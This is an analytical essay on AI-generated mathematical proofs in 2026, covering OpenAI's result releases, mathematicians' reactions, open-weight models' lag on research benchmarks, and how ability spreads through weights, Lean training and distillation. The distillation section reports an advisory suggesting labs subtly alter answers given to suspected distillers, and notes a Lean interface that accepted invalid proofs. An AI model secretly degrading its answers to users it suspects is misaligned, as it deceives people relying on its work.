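Publishing only ten of the prompts is harder to excuse. If almost every result came from a single prompt, OpenAI could have published the rest with little effort. It did not explain the limit when it announced the release. It might have wanted to keep its methods from competitors, or the prompts might have been nearly identical, in which case it could have said so.

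Hours of ChatGPT Pro give readers a rough idea of how much computing was used but not what it cost, and the highest figure in the estimate by Leech and colleagues is ten times the lowest. The unit is also a product that OpenAI sells, and AGMAI had strongly recommended that laboratories not use mathematical results to market their models.

Experts had mixed impressions of the papers. Dana Moshkovitz, whom Aaronson quotes, found many of the citations in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture irrelevant or confusing. She complained that the paper invoked earlier work without discussing why it could be used when known results seemed to rule that out. Roman Sauer was more positive. He found that two papers built on a favourite trick of his to solve two very different problems, and he called the solutions "deeply creative". His comment appears in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions*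 (2026), a collection of short comments that mathematicians sent in during the first few days.

OpenAI said it would give details of the funding later. It named neither an amount nor an institution, so mathematicians could not yet judge whether OpenAI would give up control over the money.

### Amazement and anger

Many of the comments in the collection are more about the mathematics than about OpenAI. Tim Santens had regarded the result on the zeta function as "complete science fiction". Xiaolei Wu found that OpenAI had solved almost all the major open problems in his field, group theory, about a year sooner than he had expected. Henry Bradford worried that bright young people would no longer have a reason to spend years learning the subject.

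Henry Wilton was much more critical of OpenAI. He described open problems as a resource that mathematicians have built up over decades or centuries, and said that the release gave them no time to prepare for losing so many at once. He objected that the papers named no authors and that OpenAI had not submitted them to journals, and that it had disclosed neither its failure rate nor how it chose the problems. He seems mistaken about the failure rate, since OpenAI had published the number of attempts. His point about selection is stronger, because 4,000 attempts could include many easy problems or very few.

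The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) rejected the whole exercise. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," its communications group wrote in *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026). The association accused OpenAI of claiming legitimacy from AGMAI while ignoring AGMAI's central premise, and called the release of more than 700 files at once "a demonstration of power".

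Aaronson was glad to see mathematicians and computer scientists press AI companies to behave better, but he found the Association's position untenable. He argued that anyone, even a hated corporation, may try to solve an open problem, and that the objectors gave no reason why holding back would serve the public. He added that nobody could enforce such restraint once anyone with a GPT or Claude subscription has the same capabilities.

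The Association was right that OpenAI had refused AGMAI's first request. But its charge of "total disregard" for the norms of research is too strong, because OpenAI published its attempts and many Lean proofs in response to AGMAI's requests for such things. The Association appealed to the public interest but did not explain how the release harmed that interest. Aaronson's point about enforcement holds fully for models that people have downloaded. It holds less well for subscription services, because OpenAI and Anthropic could refuse to let subscribers work on famous problems, at least when they recognise the attempt.

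### Two proofs in one day

On 23 November Anthropic released a proof of a major result, VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released its own proof within hours. Both companies posted their papers in their own GitHub repositories and supplied Lean proofs. On a first reading, Aaronson found the techniques similar. Both papers involve some kind of compression and end with diagonalization, a classic method that builds an object differing from every entry on a list.

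It is unclear whether OpenAI rushed its paper out because Anthropic had published, or had planned to release it that day anyway. If both companies fully explained how they came to work on the problem, as AGMAI asks, readers could tell independent discovery from a response to a rumour. Buckmaster had to ask OpenAI privately in September which it was.

Rivalry puts a company that waits at a disadvantage. In September OpenAI could announce that it had more than 100 results and hold back the details for two weeks while it took advice. If it had waited two weeks in November, Anthropic would have had the only published proof during that time. AGMAI itself wants significant results released as soon as possible, so publishing quickly was not a breach. But it takes time to search the literature carefully, write a readable paper and find a mathematician who can explain the argument, and a company in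 a race will be tempted to leave these until later.

Companies seem more likely to keep providing Lean proofs under competition, and Aaronson describes such proofs as expected by now. AI can now produce them quickly, and they help a company establish its claim before anyone has understood the paper. Competition therefore favours requests that are quick to meet and help a company prove that it solved a problem. It discourages companies from meeting the request to stop testing internal models, because a company that stopped alone would leave the remaining famous problems to its rival.

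### Why OpenAI complied as far as it did

OpenAI's reputation among mathematicians probably mattered most. As Hairer noted, it sought their advice in response to the medallists' statement, and it has a commercial interest in their opinion. When it announced its August results, OpenAI mentioned a programme that gives 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models. Such a programme benefits OpenAI less if the recipients resent the company. Its selective compliance fits this explanation, since it did things that improved its image and required little sacrifice, but refused the request that would have constrained its research.

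It also mattered that mathematicians could reach people able to speak for the company. Buckmaster could question OpenAI and say publicly which questions it had not answered. AGMAI could send one document to one organisation, which then decided how to release all 372 sets of papers. OpenAI's staff mathematicians probably helped as well, because they recognised how unusual the results were and already understood why their colleagues cared about citations and readable proofs.

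People who use AI models on their own vary widely in how well they know a field's customs and how much of a reputation they have in it. On the day of the two VP ≠ VNP proofs, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, the cheapest ways to connect all the points of a network. It uses no randomness, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, a combination researchers had sought for decades. The three wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra, a publicly available model, had generated the main ideas entirely, and that they had then verified and simplified the argument. This is close to AGMAI's procedure for papers that a human understands, and no laboratory had to organise it. The three researchers know the customs of their field and have reputations in it. This would be equally true if they had used an open-weight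 model.

An anonymous user has no such reputation to lose and may not know the customs. Groups of users are an intermediate case. Pace Nielsen, a mathematician at Brigham Young University, commented on Aaronson's post that people were using a public website to contribute money and AI agents to a joint attempt to prove P ≠ NP. Mathematicians could ask the site's organisers to publish their prompts and failed attempts, and if the organisers refused, could criticise them as they criticised OpenAI. Mathematicians could not do the same with contributors who left and continued on their own machines, because they would not know who those people were.

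## How far open-weight models trail in research mathematics

If anyone could download a model as good as the best from OpenAI or Anthropic, norms that cover only a few laboratories would already miss many of the strongest results. Some evidence suggests that open-weight models are close to that level, but the gap is much wider in research mathematics. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* advertised "frontier performance" in July 2026, and a few days later Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) placed the model second on a test of office work, narrowly behind Claude Fable 5. In October, First Proof (2026), a testing project run by mathematicians, gave ten unpublished research problems to five AI systems. The best closed system solved nine, and the system built on Kimi K3 solved none.

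### Measuring the lag

To express the gap in time, take an open-weight model's score on some benchmark and look up when a closed model first did as well. For an open-weight model m:

lag(m) = t(m) − min { t(c) : c is a closed model and score(c) ≥ score(m) }

Here t(m) is the day on which m's weights became public, and t(c) is the day on which the public could first use c.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, made this calculation with an index from Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, on 4 November. K3.1 Pro scores 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier, on 1 September. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind.

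Raschka also reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the same closed model on 3 December. This figure includes the 29 days since 4 November. Unlike the lag at release, which is fixed, it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December, but Ergo's score of 323 was too low to reset the count.

The formula also gives the shortest wait for each new model, because it uses only the highest level the model reached. Claude Fable 5 had passed 323 in June. If Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to do the same, people who wanted that level of ability with open weights waited 148 days. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, measured this kind of wait for particular closed models. It estimated that open models took until July 2024 to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. They matched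 GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after its release.

Averages over several months give somewhat longer lags than Raschka's 64 days. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap averaged 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla also puts the lag at about four months. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months, so the lag shows little sign of shrinking towards zero. Dborin had forecast in *Prediction* that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. On that day Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 in Raschka's comparison, the highest of the public closed models and 31 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro.

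All these figures come from general indexes, which combine tests of coding, knowledge, reasoning and other skills. A model can do well on them without being able to prove a new theorem.

### Ten problems and thirty reviewers

First Proof uses questions from mathematicians' own research. The contributors have already solved them, with proofs of at most 12 pages, but have not made the proofs public, so a model cannot have seen the answers in training. The third batch had ten problems, in fields ranging from geometry and topology to statistics and dynamics. The organisers ran the five systems between 2 and 5 October. Each system had 24 hours and one attempt at each problem, with no human input.

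Thirty reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October to grade the answers without knowing which system had written them. They graded correctness, exposition and the crediting of earlier work separately. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and that an answer counted as correct if it scored 0.5 or higher. A system that submitted nothing scored zero on that problem, which was better than the score for a bad proof.

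| System | Underlying model | Web search | Correct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, an academic team's harness | Several closed models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 | Yes | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, tested directly | GPT-6 Astra | Yes | 7 |
| MerLean, an academic team's harness | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | Yes | 4 |
| Siege, Anthropic's harness | Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 3 |
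| Humanize | Kimi K3, with open weights | No | 0 |

Siege submitted nothing for five of the ten problems, and every proof that Humanize submitted contained major errors. The reviewers found Humanize generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading public model of December 2025. If they are right, K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, trailed by more than seven months in research mathematics at release, compared with 95 days on Raschka's index. The seven-month figure rests on the reviewers' informed impression, because GPT-5.2 Pro was not among the five systems and they were comparing Humanize with what they knew of older models.

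Humanize failed even though its run cost about $2,000, slightly more than ProofCouncil's $1,888. GPT-6 Astra on its own cost $36 for all ten problems, or about $5 per correct answer. ProofCouncil cost over fifty times as much as Astra and produced two more correct answers. First Proof raises the concern that such costs could become a barrier to basic research.

Ten problems are a small sample. If a system solves each problem independently with probability p, it fails on all ten with probability (1 − p)^10. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

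p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Humanize's score of zero out of ten is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. A system that solved 5% of such problems would score zero about 60% of the time. At the same confidence level, GPT-6 Astra's true rate is 39% or higher, so luck is a poor explanation for the difference between Astra and Humanize. Luck could explain the difference between Siege and Humanize. If three correct answers were distributed at random among the two systems' twenty attempts, Siege would get all three about one time in ten.

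A low success rate could still matter for mathematics. If a thousand people each gave one problem like these to a system that solved 5% of them, they would get about 50 correct proofs and perhaps 950 wrong ones. Someone would have to identify the correct ones. Humanize could not do this for its own proofs, even though the scoring favored withholding bad ones.

It is also unclear how much of the failure was due to Kimi K3 and how much to Humanize. MerLean used GPT-6 Astra and solved fewer problems than Astra did alone, so a harness may not help a strong model and may even reduce its performance. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should judge the whole workflow, including the model, tools, budget and any human help. By that standard, First Proof tested Humanize and not Kimi K3. Running K3 and Astra in the same harness would have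 given a cleaner comparison of the two models.

Humanize also had no web search, which three of the closed systems had, but this probably made little difference. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues later ran their own harness, Ansatz, on the same ten problems with GPT-6 Astra and no web access. It solved eight within the time limit and a ninth after they lifted the limit. A language model checked these results against the published answers, which is a lower standard than that of First Proof's referees. Even so, a strong model could evidently do well on these problems without searching the web.

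Anthropic and OpenAI have given First Proof unrestricted donations, and Nikhil Srivastava, one of First Proof's organisers, is a member of AGMAI. These ties probably did not affect the scores much, because the reviewers did not know whose answers they were reading, and First Proof published the problems, the answers, the referees' reports and the system logs.

First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists Kimi K3 as Humanize's only base model. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out a month after the test, so the next batch, planned for the first half of January 2027, could include that model. First Proof will test open-weight and closed systems separately because the gap between them is now so large, and it wants to find out how open-weight systems fail. Knowing this should help developers, though separate tests may make the lag harder to estimate.

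### Open-weight models on open problems

Epoch AI and the mathematician Thomas Bloom built a benchmark from problems that, unlike First Proof's, had no human solution. Bloom runs a website that catalogues Paul Erdős's questions, and he chose those that seemed hardest and most interesting from the 652 still unsolved. The benchmark, described in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), has 68 conjectures stated in Lean. A model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers but no internet access.

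Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives results for five models, all closed. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 solved none, and neither did OpenAI's older models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved three more, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000.

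These results don't directly measure open-weight models. However, Kimi K3.1 Pro is about as good as Claude Fable 5.1 on Raschka's general index, and Fable 5.1 scored zero on these problems. Unless Kimi K3.1 Pro is unusually strong in mathematics, it would probably score at or near zero too. The problems and the harness are public, and a full run to check this would cost at most $20,400.

A model that is good at mathematics can still score low on this benchmark, because it may find a correct argument but run out of money while formalizing it. An 18-page proof about Erdős's unit distance problem took 1.2 million lines of Lean to formalize, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet formalized.

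Moonshot helped produce the most detailed comparison between its model and Astra. TCSExam, published on 5 November, is a set of 100 research tasks in theoretical computer science. Five researchers from Moonshot, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute wrote it, including Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin. Twenty of the tasks are theorems from recent papers, which the model must prove in Lean. The Chinese journalist 郑 (2026) reports in *姚期智杨植麟首次联手给 AI 出的博士级题目，Kimi 多画出了「关键一条边」* that GPT-6 Astra proved 14 of the 20. Kimi K3 proved at least three when given only the statement and the necessary definitions, at least four with intermediate lemmas, and at least seven with an outline of the proof.

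Kimi K3 can therefore prove some research-level theorems, which a score of zero out of ten might have left in doubt. But these theorems came from public papers, and some may have been in K3's training data. K3 also did much better when given a proof outline, which suggests that it had particular trouble finding an approach to the proof. In one attempt it completed seven intermediate steps, or 87.5% of the checkpoints, but could not finish the proof. Astra's large lead is fairly convincing because people from Moonshot designed the test and had no reason to make K3 look weak.

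TCSExam also produced the best-known new result credited to an open-weight model. The task was to join 124 points with as many lines as possible without creating a triangle or a four-sided loop. Kimi K3 found an arrangement with 630 lines, beating the previous record of 629, and a program checked it. This improved the lower bound, but the true maximum is still unknown. OpenAI's internal model had already beaten a human record for this kind of construction in May, when it found arrangements with more unit distances than Erdős thought possible, so 郑 is wrong to present K3's result as the first by an AI.

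A weaker model can also set a record of this kind more easily than it can prove a general theorem, because it can try many arrangements and use a short program to reject the bad ones immediately. Most of OpenAI's October results were not of this kind. Leech and colleagues count only 78 of the 372, or 21%, as counterexamples, and most of the rest prove or disprove a general statement in some other way.

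TCSExam also included 30 open conjectures. 字母榜's *姚期智杨植麟联手，让数学家松了一口气* (2026), another Chinese account, reports that none of the models tested settled one by itself. GPT-6 Astra came closest, extending a known result about matrices over a field with five elements from dimension eight to dimension nine.

None of these tests records an open problem that someone fully settled with an open-weight model, but that does not prove it has never happened. Erdős alone left hundreds of unsolved questions, many of them obscure, and someone may have answered one with a downloaded model without naming the model. The tests also do not show how good Kimi K3.1 Pro is at research, because First Proof and TCSExam reported results for its predecessor and Epoch AI began with closed models only.

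### Why mathematics lags further

School contests no longer show a gap between open-weight and closed models. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 solved 28 of 30 problems from the AIME, an American competition for high-school students. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 29, although it scores 8 points lower than K3 on Epoch AI's general index. The best open-weight and closed models are also 8 points apart on average, so the AIME cannot detect a gap of that size. Tests like this make open-weight models look closer to closed ones than they are.

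Open models trail on more advanced proofs. In July 2026, *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) compared models on proofs at two levels. GPT-5.5, the best closed model tested, scored 64.5 on the undergraduate set and 48.9 on a more advanced one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best open model, scored 54.0 and 40.0, more than four-fifths of GPT-5.5's score on each set. Three months later, First Proof tested newer models on harder problems, and the result was seven to zero in favor of closed models.

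A moderate difference in skill could produce a large gap in completed proofs. Suppose a proof needs 50 steps and any wrong step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the proof 61% of the time, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it only 8% of the time. This calculation leaves out a model's ability to detect and repair its mistakes, but open-weight models also seem to be worse at detecting them.

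*K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper from the developers of a family of open-source models, tests how well AI systems find known errors in mathematics papers. GPT-6 Astra found 77.4% of 717 issues, including 45 of the 47 serious ones. Kimi K3 found 48.8% and missed 15 of the serious ones. The six open-weight models together found 526 different issues, fewer than the 555 that Astra found alone. A harness for proofs depends heavily on this skill, because it usually has one copy of the model check what another has written. If the checker misses nearly a third of the serious errors, many faulty proofs will get through, which may be what happened to Humanize.

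Developers also know what is in a public benchmark and can train for that kind of question. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. First Proof's problems are secret until after the test, so it is unsurprising that a model did worse there than on well-known tests. The First Proof reviewers' comparison implies that Kimi K3 is at least seven months behind, which is roughly consistent with the lag on private benchmarks.

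Commercial incentives may also keep open-weight models behind. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) expects businesses to use open models increasingly for repetitive tasks, and expects this success to attract more investment in efficient, specialised models. A developer that earns its income this way has little commercial reason to spend heavily on research mathematics, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic clearly want to solve famous problems, if only for the publicity. The lag could still shrink quickly if someone trained an open-weight model specifically for proofs or on a stronger model's output. OpenAI's and Google's systems reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad in July. Four months later, in November, DeepSeek published the weights of a specialised model that had also reached that level.

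The contrast also arises partly because nine to zero is a difference in scores, while four months is a length of time. If closed models go from solving almost none of a set of problems to most of them within a few months, an open-weight model a few months behind will score close to zero. The same lag would produce a small difference in scores on a test where closed models had improved slowly.

### Counting internal models

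The formula for lag starts the clock when the public can first use a closed model, but the developer has had the model for some time before that. If it kept the model internal for h days after it reached a given score, the lag behind the developer's own frontier is

lag including internal models = lag behind public models + h

This applies to both general ability and mathematics. For GPT-6 Astra, h was at least a month, the time between OpenAI's ten results of August and the model's release. Raschka acknowledges that laboratories' private models may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier. Outsiders cannot calculate h exactly, because companies rarely publish the date an internal model first reached a score.

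Leaving out internal models is especially serious in mathematics, because they produced many of the year's best results. At the beginning of September, Astra had solved two of Bloom's 68 conjectures in Epoch AI's official run, or five counting extra attempts. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of 6 October. Leech and colleagues note that the release also claimed to settle 90 problems from an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. An internal model had produced these results, so a comparison with public models would leave out the strongest mathematical system known at the time.

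OpenAI announced the unit distance result on 20 May. As of 3 December, 197 days later, nobody had reported a comparable proof produced with an open-weight model. Unless someone has produced one without saying so, open-weight models trail internal models in research mathematics by more than six months, and the lag is still growing.

### How long laboratory norms cover the strongest results

For now, norms aimed at OpenAI and Anthropic cover the organisations behind most of the strongest results. The lag between open-weight models and the leading closed ones suggests how long that will remain true for results of a given difficulty. GPT-6 Astra became public around the beginning of September 2026. If open-weight models stay four months behind, one with Astra's general ability will appear around January 2027. If they stay more than seven months behind in research mathematics, as the reviewers'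 view of Kimi K3 implies, one that matches Astra in that field will appear after April 2027. With a lag of eight to ten months, the range for private benchmarks, it would appear between May and July 2027.

These dates are rough because the mathematical estimate is based on one open-weight system and ten problems. They could be too early if laboratories improve their internal models faster than others can copy them, or too late if Kimi K3.1 Pro is much better at proofs than K3. But an estimate in years would be hard to defend. AGMAI's advice took about a week to write, but journals and professional societies usually need far longer to agree on new rules, so they would do well to write those rules for authors who may have used any model.

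The laboratories will probably still produce the most impressive proofs after an open-weight model matches Astra, because they will have newer internal models and far more computing power. But Astra answered seven of First Proof's ten questions for $36 in total, and if an open-weight model could do the same at a similar price, almost any mathematician or hobbyist could afford to try it on hundreds of smaller problems.

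## How mathematical ability passes from one model to many

If an open-weight model matched GPT-6 Astra in mathematics, other developers could soon match it too, either by training the released model further or by training a different one on its answers. Today's open-weight models already gained some of their ability in these ways, partly from other open models and partly, according to the US government, from Claude and GPT. Closed laboratories can obstruct some of this spread, but nobody can stop the rest.

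### Copying and running the weights

Downloading a model costs little. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026) grants permission "free of charge, to any person", apart from its conditions for large businesses. Running the model is the expensive part, mainly because the machine needs enough fast memory to hold all the weights:

memory in bytes ≈ number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

According to Moonshot AI's model card, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, or parameters, stored at about four bits each, which comes to 1.4 terabytes. The files take 1.56 terabytes, probably because Moonshot stores some parts at higher precision. The model uses only 104 billion parameters to produce each token. This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need different parameters.

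A user posting on Moonshot AI's page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, ran Kimi K3 on two servers whose 16 H200 graphics processors had about 2.3 terabytes of memory in total. The model took 13 minutes to start and produced about 147 tokens per second while handling 54 requests at once. At that speed, the 31 million tokens of Anthropic's Riemann example would take about two and a half days, and the 130 billion of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort would take 28 years. Newer B300 processors have more memory, so one server with eight of them is enough. Either setup probably costs several hundred thousand dollars, and most people would rent it or use a hosting company.

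Moonshot could have prevented this by keeping the weights to itself. A host can now remove only its own copy, and there are many hosts, including NVIDIA, which did not help develop the model. In July 2026, 25 companies and organisations signed NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which strongly supports open weights but grants that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them and that modified versions are hard to trace.

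### Training an open model to prove theorems

DeepSeekMath-V2, from November 2025, is an early case of released weights with competition-level ability. DeepSeek's main difficulty was that a proof in ordinary prose has no answer key, so a computer cannot easily mark it. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe how the company trained a marker. It collected 17,503 contest problems from the website Art of Problem Solving, had a model attempt them, and paid experts to grade a sample of the proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. One model learned to imitate their grading. DeepSeek then used it to train a model that writes proofs and assesses its own work, with this reward for answers in the right format:

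reward = 0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment)

A model that submits a worthless proof can receive a reward of up to 0.24 if it rates the proof as worthless, but no reward if it rates it as perfect. In the last two rounds of training, automatic grading entirely replaced the experts.

The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human scored 90. To do this, it searched through up to about 8,000 candidate proofs per problem. Willison (2025), in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2*, noted that proprietary models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had previously dominated this kind of mathematics. Now anyone could download a model that did about as well, as a 689-gigabyte file under a permissive licence.

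Lean can mark formal proofs, so developers who work with them do not need to train a marker. A model writes a proof, Lean accepts or rejects it, and training makes attempts like the accepted ones more likely. The French company Mistral AI (2026) trained *Leanstral 1.5*, released in July, partly in this way. The model submitted a proof, read Lean's error messages and tried again until it succeeded or ran out of budget. For *Pythagoras-Prover*, Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had the open-weight prover Goedel-Prover-V2 attempt many problems, kept the proofs that Lean accepted, and trained models of the same size and smaller on the resulting 800,000 examples.

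The table compares open-weight provers on miniF2F, a set of 244 contest and course problems stated in Lean.

| Model | Parameters | Main training method | miniF2F score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (April 2025) | 671 billion | Splitting proofs into smaller goals, then reinforcement learning | 88.9% with 8,192 attempts | Jiang and colleagues |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (August 2025) | 32 billion | Generated proofs, with corrections guided by Lean | 92.6% with 1,024 attempts | Jiang and colleagues |
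| Pythagoras-Prover-4B (June 2026) | 4 billion | Lean-checked proofs from an open model, easiest first | 86.1% with 32 attempts | Leang and colleagues |
| Pythagoras-Prover-32B (June 2026) | 32 billion | As above | 93.0% | Leang and colleagues |
| Leanstral 1.5 (July 2026) | 119 billion, about 6.5 billion active | Reinforcement learning with Lean's feedback | 100% | Mistral AI |

With 32 attempts each, Pythagoras-Prover-4B scored 86.1% and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 scored 82.4%, although Pythagoras-Prover-4B is less than a hundredth of the size. At 16 bits per parameter it takes up 8 gigabytes, so a good laptop can hold a model with a level of ability that needed a server little more than a year earlier.

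These scores probably exaggerate the models' general skill. When Leang and colleagues made small changes to the miniF2F problems, every model they tested did worse, so part of each score may come from familiarity with the originals. Leanstral 1.5 solved 587 of 672 Putnam problems at about $4 each when it could use four million tokens per attempt, but only 44 when it could use 50,000. It also solved just 34 of 100 PhD-level algebra problems, which are still easier than most open questions.

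Training with Lean can also go wrong if the software around it is faulty. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, found that a common interface to Lean sometimes accepted invalid proofs, so they had to check their model's results separately. Their prover is much weaker than those in the table, at 50.8% on miniF2F, but they trained it from scratch with less than a ten-thousandth of the computing used for AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's closed prover. They also published everything needed to repeat the work. A small academic group can therefore build a prover without starting from any company's weights. If it starts from released weights instead, the company that made them cannot prevent the further training.

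### Distillation and the dispute of 2026

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Pythagoras-Prover is an example that involves only open-weight models, and no one objected because the licences allow it. To distil a closed model, a developer has to pay for its answers. GPT-6 Astra cost $36 for ten research problems in First Proof's test, so 100,000 attempts at similar problems would cost about $360,000. A developer that asked for formal proofs would pay more per attempt but could use Lean to reject the wrong ones.

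The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 turned this into a public dispute. Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the release had squeezed a year of unresolved policy debate into one news cycle. NVIDIA and its co-signatories published their open letter on 24 July. The co-signatories included Meta, Mistral and other developers of open-weight models, but none of the Chinese companies later accused. The signatories defended distillation as a normal technique for improving and testing models. They accepted that unlawful extraction from closed models was a legitimate concern, but wanted governments to address it through narrow legal measures rather than restrict the technique.

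On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint cybersecurity advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of breaking American developers' terms of use, often through proxy services that hide where a request comes from. The agencies call distillation legitimate in itself, but object that it is the core of how these companies build models. They say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that mathematics was among the abilities it distilled from American models.

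Closed laboratories had also complained. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed distillation campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese laboratories. It adds that neither Anthropic's figures nor the U.S. agencies' advisory measures how much Chinese AI depends on distillation. Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

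It is hard to tell how much of Kimi K3's mathematical ability came from Claude, because Moonshot has not disclosed its training data. Claude Fable 5 became public only about a month before K3, so Moonshot could have used its answers only late in training, although that is when developers usually teach a model to reason through problems. The advisory is also careless in places. It dates DeepSeek's campaign to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out at the end of September 2025. It also includes gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI had released that model's weights under a permissive licence. The agencies' general claim may well be right, but "core" is stronger than the public evidence supports.

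A closed laboratory can act against distillation because the requests pass through its servers. The agencies advise companies to look for suspicious patterns, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. A mathematician running a harness from a new account might look like a distiller and unknowingly receive deliberately worse proofs. Lean would catch the errors in a formal proof, but an expert might spend weeks finding them in an informal one. Martindale adds that laboratories have much more trouble stopping a developer that buys other people's conversations with a model.

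Outside developers cannot distil an internal model by querying it, because they have no access to it. Internal models produced most of the year's famous proofs, and outsiders can learn from them only through what OpenAI and Anthropic choose to publish.

### Borrowing a harness

A competent programmer can often rebuild a harness from a good description. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes several built at Google DeepMind. The simplest prompts Gemini 3.1 Pro for a Lean proof and returns Lean's error messages so that the model can revise it. If the proof still has gaps at the end of a session, the model writes notes on what it has learned, and a new session starts from those notes. The most elaborate harness also ranks partial proofs and uses AlphaProof for individual steps.

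The elaborate harness solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, at a few hundred dollars per problem. The simple one then solved the same nine, though it cost more on the hardest. The comparison favors the simple harness, because DeepMind tried it only on problems the elaborate one had already solved. Even so, most of the ability evidently came from Gemini and Lean, and an outsider can copy the rest in an afternoon.

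First Proof has published the source code of the harnesses in its October test, including the winner, ProofCouncil. Anyone who runs ProofCouncil as designed still has to buy access to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI can refuse. They could swap in Kimi K3 without anyone's permission, but would probably get much worse results, as Humanize did. So a published harness currently spreads little ability by itself, but it would matter much more once an open-weight model was good enough to use in one.

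### Published proofs as training material

The openness that the declarations ask for also helps people train models. AGMAI wants laboratories to publish formal proofs, prompts and at least a summary of the model's reasoning. Kripner and Straka wrote a tool that takes any Lean project and records, for each step of a proof, what remained to be proved and which command the author used. It extracted 92,927 proofs in this form from Mathlib, Lean's main library. Someone could run the same tool on Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, which contains 29,500 intermediate theorems, about 12% of the number of proofs in Mathlib.

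A laboratory could publish only the prose and hold back the Lean file, but others can now make their own. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a harness that turned two papers on Erdős problems, along with a list of the theorems to prove, into about 27,000 lines of complete Lean proofs. A published argument may also help a weaker model even if the model isn't trained on it. For instance, Kimi K3 did much better on the TCSExam test when it had an outline of the proof.

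The model's reasoning is the most sensitive item because it shows how the model found an approach and which ideas it abandoned. The agencies list extracting such reasoning among distillers' advanced tactics. If OpenAI published the full reasoning behind its October results, as some mathematicians would like, it would give competitors material that the US government advises it to protect.

Publishing proofs still seems to benefit science much more than it helps competitors. Mathematicians cannot check or build on a proof they have not seen. A laboratory that withheld proofs could still train its own models on them, so withholding would widen the gap between the laboratory and everyone else, which is the opposite of what AGMAI wants. The published material is also a small part of what developers can use. OpenAI released 372 results in October, while Leang and colleagues made 800,000 examples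 from public problems. Lambert counts scientific progress among the main reasons people want open models, and the argument is stronger for proofs because they contribute almost nothing to mathematics if nobody may read them.

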